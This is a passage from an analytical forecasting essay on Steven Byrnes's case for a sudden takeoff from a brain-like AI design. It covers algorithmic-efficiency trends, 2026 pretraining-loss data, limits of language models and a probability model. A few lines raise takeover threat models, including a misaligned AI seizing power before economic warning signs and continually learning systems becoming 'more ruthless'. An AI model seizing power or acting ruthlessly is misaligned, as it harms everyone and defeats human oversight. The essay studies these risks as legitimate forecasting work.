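| Software better fitted to the chips | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

Only the first factor comes from a measured trend, a 30% yearly improvement in FLOP per dollar. The others are guesses that multiply to the right total, so the comparison shows only that his account is possible.

If a brain-like design didn't rely on training data, the relevant figure for the takeoff argument would be the 12.5-fold improvement that remains after leaving out data and hardware. If Byrnes's 2 × 10²² FLOP were right for a mature design, a first version 12.5 times less efficient would need 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which thousands of groups could afford. The remaining 12.5-fold improvement would therefore hardly delay a takeoff.

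Byrnes allows for a larger speedup at the very beginning. He thinks careful programming could make a hastily written first version 20 times faster, and perhaps another three times faster many months later. He expects such gains to run out because a chip can't do useful work more than 100% of the time. But engineers still have to reach that limit, and some of their work may come after the first impressive result.

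Measuring progress by efficiency also leaves out some of the most important improvements. Byrnes lists several that he doesn't think can be expressed as a reduction in the computing needed, including training on human preferences, step-by-step reasoning and the use of tools. He also couldn't estimate the value of the inventions that let models handle long texts. Together, these methods turned a text predictor into a system that can do long pieces of work, and researchers discovered most of them years after the transformer.

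Evidence from 2026 suggests that this omission is large. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's base models, which have only been trained to predict text, hardly improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He attributes almost all of the company's progress in that period to later stages of training and the shift to reasoning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those whose base models predicted text equally well, scores on an index of many benchmarks still rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best downloadable reasoning models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

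Byrnes can reply that a brain-like system wouldn't need these additions, because it wouldn't start from imitation. That is consistent, but it gives up much of the support he hoped to draw from language models. Their core algorithm has had few large changes, but there has been a great deal of valuable research around it. If a brain-like design also needed new training signals and environments, as Marblestone's view suggests, that surrounding research would be the better precedent.

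### Estimates that point the other way

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that better methods were making computing about four times as effective each year. He said every leading company was steadily making discoveries, many of which improved efficiency 1.2-fold, some twofold and occasionally one tenfold. Byrnes calculates that this implies at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years, and suspects double counting. For example, a company might use 60% of its chips' capacity, buy more chips, see usage fall to 40% because the larger number is harder to coordinate, and then get back to 60%. Its engineers may record a 1.5-fold gain from better methods, but an outsider would see only that the company used more computing.

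Some double counting is likely. But Amodei sees results that companies don't publish, which Byrnes has to infer from outside. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of even faster gains, around tenfold a year, and guesses how companies calculate them. In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP and, a year later, a better one with 3 × 10²⁵. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, it should use the new methods to train a model with the old 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

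The difference in Davidson's example is small because the models are only a year apart, while Ho and colleagues looked back over more than a decade. He concludes that scale only slightly inflates the recent figures companies report. He is mainly interested in whether AI could speed up its own development when the supply of chips barely grows. For Byrnes's argument, it matters that the transformer's growing advantage can explain the historical 22,000-fold figure but little of what companies report now.

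Image recognition methods also kept getting more efficient for years after an impressive first result. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computing needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

The estimates imply very different waiting times if a first system is a thousand times less efficient than it could be, as Greenblatt suggests:

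| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Years to gain a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core algorithm of language models since 2018 | 1.3 times | 26 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 13 |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 7 |
| Amodei | AI companies in 2025 | 4 times | 5 |
| Rumours that Davidson mentions | AI companies in 2026 | 10 times | 3 |

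Byrnes expects the fastest takeoff but gives the slowest yearly rate of past progress. He thinks progress was slow because little was left to find. Slow progress could also mean that plenty was left but was hard to find, which would be the situation least favorable to a fast takeoff. The yearly rate is consistent with both explanations, but large gains late in a design's life would be evidence against his.

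One such gain came in September 2026. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company, which has far fewer chips than the largest developers, matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the FLOP. The run cost about $500,000. Magic then spent about $4 million on a run ten times larger and beat every openly available base model at predicting text. Nine years after the transformer was introduced, large efficiency gains were evidently still possible, at least over the methods open developers were using. This is some evidence against the idea that researchers quickly approach a ceiling, and for the idea that a small group can get ahead through better methods.

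### The 2026 fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that modern AI's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He proposes that companies use how well models predict text as a measure for agreeing on shared safety limits.

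The measure is called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how it is calculated. A tester gives the model part of a text, notes the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average over many tokens, and a lower loss is better. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct token, and 0.76 to 47%.

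Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's own software. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. A drop from 0.8 to 0.7 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and about eight months at the later one.

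The figure of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4, and that the record may not correct for this. He also relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz still thinks the acceleration is probably real.

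Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the faster fall came from better methods. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training FLOP on the x-axis, which would help answer that question. If the recent models used far more computing than earlier ones, the faster fall would be weak evidence about how much research a working design still needs, but if they used about the same amount, it would be strong evidence of large improvements in method.

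gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the LessWrong forum, offers an explanation that combines the two. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research all at once, and then used chips that it had accumulated in the meantime. The five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2 Astra would leave enough time for a large training run, which outsiders usually put at three or four months.

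Anthropic's data fit this explanation reasonably well. In December, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the bend is sharper at OpenAI than at Anthropic, which suggests that much of it reflects OpenAI making up for its earlier slow progress.

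If the backlog explanation is right, the acceleration supports Greenblatt's view of how much research follows a working design, because two years of work on a mature architecture yielded enough improvements to help produce the largest fall in loss since GPT-4. The acceleration would also show that many small improvements can look like one sudden jump when a company applies them together, so a sudden result in a new design would not prove that a single insight caused it.

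If AI systems sped up research by doing it themselves, that would favour the effort route to a fast takeoff, in which there is a lot of research to do but it gets done quickly. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says in its post that many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027. Such advances would be further evidence that the current design still has plenty of room for improvement, whether people or AI systems made them.

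Techkoll reports that the usual measures of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, don't show the same bend. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, so reasoning can raise benchmark scores even when the base model has barely changed. Kaplan likewise says that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased ability while leaving loss almost unchanged. Reasoning may have kept the indices rising while pretraining was stuck, which would hide the later change of pace. Whether progress looks sudden depends on the measure, as it does with explosive power per kilogram and per dollar.

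Even a measure that changes smoothly may be a poor guide to when particular abilities will appear. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. People who relied on public benchmarks also had no clear sign of the bend for nine months, because it began around February 2026 and OpenAI didn't publish its record until late November.

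## Could language models get there first, or absorb the new design?

The argument's fifth premise is that language models will not reach superintelligence before someone finds a brain-like design. Byrnes wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* that they would never reach it, "not soon, not ever", whatever developers added to them. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance disagree and see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He has since explained much of his reasoning.

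### A ceiling on imitation

Byrnes expects language models to do well mainly where there are human concepts to copy, because they learn mostly by imitating what people wrote. Reinforcement learning could take them further, as it did with AlphaZero, but in a July 2026 post he argued that it has so far added little new knowledge. He estimated that even if half the computing in a training run went to reinforcement learning, it might supply only 0.01% of the information the model takes in.

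He also points to the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they answer. In reinforcement learning the reward generally depends on the answer, so the reasoning doesn't have to stay readable. If this training had remade the models, he would expect their reasoning to look like random words. But people can still mostly follow it. Critics replied that readable reasoning is weak evidence, because a mathematician can have an insight that doesn't fit into words and still write it up in ordinary language.

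Some experiments support Byrnes more directly. Given up to a thousand attempts, models without reinforcement learning could usually solve the problems that their trained versions solved. Byrnes warns that these experiments used older, openly available models. However, a team from Nvidia reported problems that the version without the training never solved.

Byrnes answers the Nvidia result with an example. Suppose a problem takes twenty correct steps, and a model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. It will succeed on average once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises the chance to 95% per step, the model will succeed about 36% of the time. Byrnes wouldn't call this a new way of solving problems, because the model could already take every step. That is fair, but a famous open problem might need only a very long series of familiar steps, and a model that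 took each of them reliably could solve it before any person did.

One commenter asked why companies would spend a fifth or more of their training compute on reinforcement learning if it taught so little. Byrnes answered that reinforcement learning makes a small change that companies badly want and can't get by imitation alone. Another commenter pointed out that companies do more than reward correct answers. For example, an expert might give a model hints until it solves a problem, and developers would then train the model on the solution with the hints removed. This commenter thought such methods could easily raise the contribution of reinforcement learning more than tenfold, but still guessed that models get more of their understanding from people than they create themselves.

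### Knowledge that builds on itself

Byrnes's other main reason is that language models lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after their main training. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares them to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories, so he tattoos clues on his body. A model can read notes while it works, but its weights, the numbers that hold its knowledge, don't change. To update it, developers have to retrain it on the old material as well as the new.

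Over thousands of years, people invented science, technology and the global economy without anyone outside humanity giving them new information. Byrnes doubts that millions of language models could do anything similar if they were sealed away for thousands of years with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. They could keep new ideas in the context window, the text a model can take in at once, but he thinks they would fail once they had to use many connected concepts that appeared only there.

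His mathematical example is the scheme, a concept that transformed algebraic geometry in the mid-twentieth century. He allows that a language model might invent something like it, but he doubts that the model could then play with the idea for months, absorb it and build a field on it. He sees the same kind of learning in everyday work. People who pack groceries for long enough get a feel for what goes where, and they rarely need to write it down.

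Nobody can run the thousand-year experiment, so it illustrates Byrnes's view but is not evidence for it. A smaller version would be practical. Byrnes guesses that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept all of it off the internet, a coding agent would be worse at using it than he would be.

The best reply to the thought experiment is that humanity progressed over millennia without any one person learning for that long. Each generation learned what it could and taught the next, and developers could do the same with models. A million copies of one model might work for a week, and developers could then train its successor on the results. Byrnes expects this to go wrong because the models would make mistakes, learn them as facts and then make more mistakes based on them.

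The mathematics supports Byrnes if nobody filters the model's output before training on it. A model that trains on a fair sample of its own output learns nothing, because it already predicts that output as well as possible. If it trains repeatedly on samples that favour its most likely answers, it only becomes more confident in them. The person who proposed the scheme replied that developers would use work that had passed experiments or human review. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about subjects where checking is slow or unreliable. In mathematics, software such as Lean can check every step of a proof. When another reader pointed to a successful system that used Lean, Byrnes objected that people had done mathematics for thousands of years without such help. He ended the discussion by saying that time would tell.

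### What Byrnes has conceded

Coding agents improved quickly over the winter of 2025–26, and in a February 2026 interview Byrnes stopped saying that language models would "plateau". He said chess programs haven't plateaued either, since they keep getting better at chess. He now claims only that language models will never match the brain in some abilities. Asked whether the agents had surprised him, he said he had never had a firm expectation, but supposed he would have been surprised.

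He attributed their success partly to the enormous amount of code online and partly to the billions of dollars AI companies spend on specialised data and practice tasks. He also bet, without great confidence, that AI would not be able to take over 80% of salaried jobs within a few years unless someone found a new design.

The interviewer, a software engineer, objected to the idea that models succeed only at what resembles their training data, since every proof combines a small set of rules and so in some sense resembles an old one. Byrnes replied that similarity has to be understood broadly. For instance, models have seen tens of thousands of math olympiad problems, which require a limited number of techniques, so a model can usually work through a new problem by trying the techniques it knows.

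This makes his view harder to test, because almost any success can count as similar to something in the training data. In 2025 he expected the world to find out "quite soon" whether language models would reach superintelligence. By July 2026 he said he found it tricky to turn the limit he had in mind into predictions about future models, and his view now implies fewer observable failures. His central claim has hardly changed, as he was still confident that language models could not invent science and technology centuries beyond ours.

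### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2025, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to explain how an important idea could remain undiscovered despite a large reward for finding it. He imagined someone saying that companies would surely have solved it if they had spent billions of dollars on it, as they had on AI, and replied that they might have, but not necessarily. Willison (2025) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who said that July that it was not clear an AI proof was coming soon. Litt listed long-term planning and consistency among the likely obstacles to AI doing good mathematical research on its own. These are close to the weaknesses Byrnes has in mind, but Litt added that some or all of the obstacles might soon be overcome.

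Sixteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the proof's length as 17.4 million lines of Lean code and notes that it also covers a more general form of the hypothesis. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof of the original hypothesis with several checking programs the day after the announcement, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Professional-grade forecasters had given only a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

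It was hard to tell from public signs of progress how close a solution was. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had improved a related result. The hypothesis predicts where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these points lie where it predicts, and Claude raised that bound to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution, but three months later Alpöge and Claude had solved it.

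Other results took much less human effort. An amateur solved a 60-year-old problem posed by Paul Erdős by giving GPT-5.4 Pro a single prompt, and the model's method seems to have been new for problems of that kind (Scientific American, *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*). In the summer, OpenAI solved ten problems on which mathematicians had made no progress on the main result for at least a decade. It said each cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) points out that it didn't say how many problems it had tried at that price and failed to solve. In September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, with the results fully written in Lean (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). In October it released 706 significant results at once.

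The Riemann proof weakens Byrnes's example and favours the imaginary opponent in his essay, because the problem was solved soon after AI companies began to invest heavily in mathematics. His logical point still holds, since a short idea can take a long time to find. But he had suggested that the hypothesis might have an elegant proof, and this one is not elegant. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it would fill about 60,000 pages, after Alpöge admitted that his original figure of 250,000 was a joke. Alessandro Maria Masullo has drafted a rival proof of about 900 pages without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it, but if it is correct, a much shorter proof was possible all along.

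The proof also counts against Byrnes's expectation that language models would help researchers in roughly the way Google does. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose where to look, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to an area where he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end, of a kind that search engines don't make.

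In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and concludes that current AI could not have done it unaided. That supports Byrnes's view that people still have to keep the larger project on track. It is weaker evidence of a permanent limit, because models were by then solving simpler problems with almost no guidance.

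### Did the models build new mathematics?

In the summer of 2026, before the Riemann proof, Byrnes compared reading an AI-generated mathematical result to being told a stranger's name, which is new but fits easily into what the listener already knows. He contrasted this with learning advanced number theory, where the student has to absorb concepts that depend on other unfamiliar concepts. His main example of an AI result was OpenAI's solution in May to the unit distance problem, another of Erdős's questions. Mathematicians with the right background could quickly understand it in terms they already used.

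The Riemann proof is a harder test of Byrnes's account. Tao had said in March that mathematicians value the problem partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or an unsuspected connection between two areas. Nobody yet understands the proof well enough to say whether its 60,000 pages contain layers of new concepts or apply known techniques at enormous length. New concepts would mean that Claude had helped to do much of what Byrnes said language models couldn't, while known techniques would be consistent with his account.

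The proof's length bears on Byrnes's claim that notes can't replace changes to a model's weights. Seventeen million lines are almost certainly far too many to fit in a model's context window, so later parts of the proof must have relied on earlier results that Claude had neither learned in training nor had in context. Lean makes this possible because anyone can use a proved result without rereading its proof. In mathematics, then, a reliable external record can serve some of the functions that Byrnes thought required continual learning.

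He could answer, as he did before, that most subjects have nothing like Lean. Nobody can check a business strategy or a theory of the cortex line by line, so errors would accumulate in the notes. This is a good answer for now, but it means he can claim only that language models can't build on their own discoveries where checking is slow.

Some people have raised their standard for AI creativity since November. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a fellow researcher who argued that AI can't be creative because it has never posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. That criticism applies less to Byrnes, because he had already distinguished inventing a concept from building a field on it in February.

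Yudkowsky reacted more strongly. Williams quotes him as saying that the hypothesis was the mathematical result people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams also raises the opposite possibility, that the kind of intelligence needed doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Evidence from other kinds of work is therefore more useful for judging Byrnes's ceiling.

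### Freelance work and running a company

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, including design and video work, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Two other leading models scored about 21% in the same comparison.

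This weakens Byrnes's February explanation for the success of coding agents. He warned against generalising from coding, because companies had made a special effort there. They have probably made an effort with other office work too, but progress has evidently spread well beyond programming and mathematics.

He has also argued that the slow adoption of AI is itself a sign of missing ability. He answers the common claim that every new technology takes time to fit into the economy by asking how skilled and enterprising people fit in without such a delay. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) quotes this reply with approval. By that standard, a rapid rise in the share of ordinary paid projects that one model can complete suggests that the gap in ability is closing.

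The index still doesn't test his main example of AGI, which is founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year. In *Foom & Doom 1* he asked readers to imagine people who could do small parts of running a company but needed angels to keep stepping in to assign tasks and hold the larger project together. On the index, clients fill the angels' role by deciding what they want and writing the instructions, and the job ends when the agent delivers the work. A founder has to choose the goals, learn from customers over several years and notice when the original plan was wrong.

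| Claim by Byrnes | Evidence to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A problem like the Riemann hypothesis might resist billions of dollars of effort | It fell within a year and a half of his essay |
| Language models will help research only in the way that other tools do | Contradicted in mathematics |
| AI mathematics fits into existing human frameworks | True of the unit distance result; unknown for the Riemann proof |
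| Notes can't replace changes to the weights | Doubtful where software can check the work; otherwise untested |
| Language models can't found and run a billion-dollar company unaided | Untouched |
| Sealed away from people, they would not build a civilisation's worth of knowledge | Untouched |

The remaining claims matter most for the fifth premise and are the slowest to test, since even a very capable system would need years to build a billion-dollar company. Language models could be close to that ability without anyone having seen it. They have repeatedly improved faster than informed people expected, so a forecaster should be much less confident in the premise than Byrnes is.

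### If language models find the new design

Even if language models have a ceiling, they might discover a design without one. In his 2025 essay, Byrnes says he doesn't expect this, because he thinks models will only assist human researchers. He adds that he isn't sure he would care, since his subject is what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

The first answer looks weaker after 2026. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. But people could do the same for research on learning algorithms, then let thousands of agents explore the possibilities.

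His own estimate of training compute makes this easier to imagine. A data centre with 100,000 H100s performs about 10²⁰ FLOP per second at full speed. If training a human-level system takes 2 × 10²² FLOP, the data centre could complete about 430 full training runs a day, spread across its chips. Small experiments would take far less compute. The less compute training takes, the more candidate designs AI agents can test, and the less likely it seems that human researchers with a few chips would find a working one first.

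Researchers have already automated a small part of such a search. A team led by David Silver at Google DeepMind let software search for the rule a reinforcement learner uses to update itself. The software tried rules on many Atari games and improved the ones that helped agents learn. The resulting rule beat the best that people had designed and also worked well on a different collection of games. The search worked better when the team gave it more varied games. The work involved simple two-dimensional games and a rule within a familiar kind of network, so it is far from a theory of the cortex.

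Finding a learning algorithm is harder to automate than finding a proof. A model can use Lean to check a proof immediately, but an algorithm that works on toy problems may fail on large ones. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like system would show little ability until late in its training, an automated search would have even less early evidence of which algorithms work.

His second answer is too hasty for estimating how long a takeoff would last, because if AI agents make the discovery, they can also do the remaining research. Greenblatt guessed that an AI company with fully automated research would have the equivalent of a million human researchers. At that rate, thirty person-years of thinking would take about sixteen minutes, and 3,000 would take about a day, so the speed of progress would depend on training runs and experiments. Takeoff could then be very fast even if much research remained,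 but it would probably start inside a large company.

### If the new method joins the old one

Developers might also add the missing ability to language models. The simplest version, which the interviewer suggested to Byrnes in February, would be a program that monitors a model at work, records what it learns and retrains the model every few days. Researchers at Google have gone further with Titans and HOPE, designs in which parts of the model keep changing as it processes text. These designs worked at modest size, but their developers hadn't compared them with any leading model.

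Byrnes thinks a language model can't pick up continual learning by imitating learners. To predict what a person will write after a year of study, the model would have to work out what that year did to the person's brain. He argues that the only practical way to know the result of millions of learning steps is to carry them out, using code that changes the weights. Developers who did this would be running a new learning algorithm, with an ordinary language model only as its starting point.

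This is a reasonable argument about what the upgrade would require, but it doesn't establish how abrupt the upgrade would be. A system built from a language model would be useful from the first day. Its new way of learning might at first only help it remember a customer's preferences, then let it learn a trade, and only later let it do original science. Millions of people would be using it the whole time. It would cross the relevance threshold early and visibly, and safety researchers could study the new method while it was still weak.

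The change would be more sudden if continual learning worked badly until developers found one missing part, then worked well in every subject at once. Starting from a language model might make this case faster than the one Byrnes describes, because the system wouldn't have to spend weeks learning from scratch. Byrnes also expects language models that could learn in this open-ended way to become more ruthless and less like today's friendly assistants. If so, evidence that current models are safe would be a poor guide to the safety of the upgraded ones.

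### If they change the world first

Even if the fifth premise is true, the world could look nothing like the one in the brain-in-a-basement story, because language models might take over much of paid work and most routine research without ever reaching superintelligence. Byrnes doubts that they could remove humanity and run the world on their own, though he is less sure they couldn't cause a catastrophe that killed everyone. He expects the new design to bring catastrophe or utopia before AI takes most people's jobs. The freelance results make that order of events less likely than it seemed when he gave the interview.

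A world full of capable language models would be better prepared in some ways. Governments would have had more reason to regulate AI, and defenders could use the models to look for vulnerable software or suspicious training runs. But that world would also have far more chips, and many more people and agents searching for something better than language models. People could therefore be more aware that AI is dangerous and still have little warning of when the new design will arrive.

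### The brain-inspired systems so far

The best-known recent attempt at a compact brain-inspired system is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which Sapient Intelligence released in 2025. It has only 27 million parameters, split between a network that updates slowly and one that updates quickly, imitating the different speeds at which parts of the brain work. Sapient tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. After training on about a thousand examples, it scored 40%, better than some much larger language models at the time.

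The organisation behind ARC-AGI then tested the model itself, and it scored 32% on puzzles the organisation had kept hidden and 2% on a harder second version of the test. When the testers replaced the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of about the same size, performance hardly changed. Much of the gain came from repeatedly feeding the model's answer back to it for improvement, especially during training. The model had also trained on the worked examples from the puzzles it would face, and training on other puzzles helped only a little.

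Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal soon got better results with a simpler model. Her Tiny Recursive Model dropped the comparison with the brain and used one small network of 7 million parameters, which repeatedly revised its own answer. It scored about 45% on the first version of the test and 8% on the second. Models of this kind cost about $1,000 to train, but each handles only one type of puzzle, and the leading language models scored considerably higher. The results show that a good idea can replace a great deal of computing on a narrow task, but they don't support the idea that copying the brain was what helped.

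The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, follows the brain more closely. It is building a system from many copies of one learning unit modelled on the cortical column. Each unit learns the shape of an object by moving a sensor over it, and the units then vote on what the object is. In tests published in 2025, the system learned to recognise 77 household objects and tell which way they were facing. It needed little training and could learn new objects without forgetting old ones.

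That last ability is a form of continual learning, which makes the project more relevant to Byrnes's argument than the puzzle solvers are. But the system doesn't use language, make long plans or do any intellectual work, and existing AI can recognise household objects. Neither it nor the puzzle solvers passed the relevance threshold with these results. Byrnes expects the right design to look about this unimpressive until shortly before superintelligence, so the weak results hardly count against him, but we would expect the same results if these designs led nowhere.

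## Turning the answers into a forecast

A forecaster can turn the argument into a number by estimating three probabilities:

- *q*: superintelligence requires a new design, because language models fall short of it.
- *h*: if so, someone gets a first impressive result from such a design by a given date.
- *s*: if that happens, superintelligence follows within two years.

Their product, *q* × *h* × *s*, is the chance that a sudden takeoff from a new design begins by that date. Each estimate must assume that the earlier events have happened. A forecaster who doubts that language models will fall short should put that doubt into *q* and leave it out of *h* and *s*. Otherwise the same doubt lowers the answer three times.

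### An example for the end of 2036

In June 2025, Byrnes gave a range of "probably 5 to 25 years", which runs from mid-2030 to mid-2050. If the probability is spread evenly over those twenty years, six and a half of them fall before the end of 2036, so *h* is 6.5 ÷ 20, or about 0.33.

| Forecaster | *q* | *h* | *s* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Byrnes | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.28 |
| In between | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
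| Sceptic | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

The 0.33 assumes, for simplicity, that the probability is spread evenly over Byrnes's range. Only that range comes from a source, and the other numbers are illustrative. Byrnes gives no probabilities for *q* or *s*, so 0.95 and 0.9 are interpretations of his statements that language models will never get there and that two years is "on the high side". He also says "probably", which leaves some chance that the date falls outside the range. If that chance is 20%, *h* could be anywhere from 0.26 (if all of it falls after 2050) to 0.46 (if all of it falls before 2030).

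His reasons for the range are informal. In *Foom & Doom 1* he defends the early end by noting that only five years passed between the first language models in 2018 and GPT-4. Developers had to build huge data centres and train a large pool of experts in that time, and a new design could use both from the start. Given where researchers are now, he doubts that anyone will succeed in under five years. For the late end, he says only that 2050 is close enough that he can't rule out the wait lasting until then.

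In this example, *s* moves the result most. Lowering it to the sceptic's value while keeping the other two close to Byrnes's values cuts the result from 0.28 to 0.06. Lowering only *q* gives 0.09, and lowering only *h* gives 0.17. But this ranking depends on how wide a range each input gets. Byrnes has also said that understanding the learning parts of the brain might take a hundred years. Anyone who takes that seriously might set *h* at 0.05, which would cut the result to 0.04 and make the discovery date the most important input. Choosing a later target date has the opposite effect. By the end of 2046, *h* on the even spread is 0.83 and the product is 0.71.

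The value of *s* should also reflect the possibility that the new design isn't brain-like. In his comment on the essay, Greenblatt says he wouldn't put most of his probability on brain-like AGI even if powerful AI turned out to be very different from language models. Suppose a new design has a 40% chance of being brain-like, and the chance of a short gap is 90% if it is brain-like and 30% if it isn't. Then *s* is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.54.

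### Evidence that affects more than one input

Decades of failure to understand the cortex are a reason to lower *h*, but they are much weaker evidence about *s*.

Progress in language models lowers *q*, since they look more likely to reach superintelligence themselves, but it also raises *h*, since they could help to find whatever they lack. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI systems take over AI research before 2029, and an 80% chance that they would then produce the new design by the end of 2036. If *h* is still 0.325 otherwise, its overall value rises to 0.56. With Byrnes-like values for *q* and *s*, the product becomes 0.48. Byrnes would reject this calculation because he expects language models only to assist people. But a forecaster who expects more from them can't count their progress only as evidence against him.

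Greenblatt's 10% probability of a sudden jump before AI can fully automate AI research already includes the uncertainty that *q* and *h* represent, so multiplying it by either one would count that uncertainty twice.

A low *q* doesn't imply a slow takeoff, either. The total chance of a fast takeoff is roughly

*q* × *h* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × *h′* × *s′*

where *h′* is the chance that language models begin their own final climb to superintelligence by the date in question, and *s′* is the chance that the climb takes less than two years. If the sceptic sets *h′* at 0.5 and *s′* at 0.6, language models contribute 0.21 and the total is 0.22. Someone close to Byrnes who accepts the same two values gets a total of 0.29. They nearly agree about the chance of a fast takeoff, but the sceptic expects it inside a company with giant data centres. The formula leaves out the case in which language models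 could get there but a new design gets there sooner, so it slightly understates the sceptic's chance of a surprise.

### A late discovery with little warning

If Byrnes's range were twenty years later, the chance of a takeoff from a new design by 2036 would fall to zero, but the expected gap between the first impressive result and superintelligence would still be under two years. People would have decades to prepare but no obvious time to start.

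Byrnes thinks AGI calls for urgent planning even if it is 25 years away, and he points out that people plan that far ahead for climate change, infrastructure and retirement. He objects to the common view that either language models will reach AGI within a couple of years or the whole idea of AGI is hype.

A late date and a fast takeoff can be causally linked. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* notes that, for a given amount of training computation, a faster takeoff implies a later AGI, because weaker systems have less time to speed up the research. In Byrnes's scenario, early versions of the new design contribute almost nothing to research.

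Extrapolating trends can't reveal when such a discovery is coming. Trends in benchmark scores, revenue and training budgets describe systems people already use. A new design doesn't affect them while it is obscure, so they would look the same whether the discovery was one year away or thirty. A forecaster can still estimate *h* from how often comparable discoveries occur across fields and how many people are searching, but this is much rougher.

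Economic statistics would help even less. The *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes a takeoff in what AI can do from one in its effects on the world, and warns that economic signs may appear long after dangerous abilities. Its extreme case is a world where regulation keeps AI out of the economy until a misaligned AI seizes power. Byrnes reaches a similar result without assuming regulation. He expects superintelligence to arrive before its developers have finished testing the new design, so the design would not yet have added anything to economic growth.

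### Forecasts that take other routes

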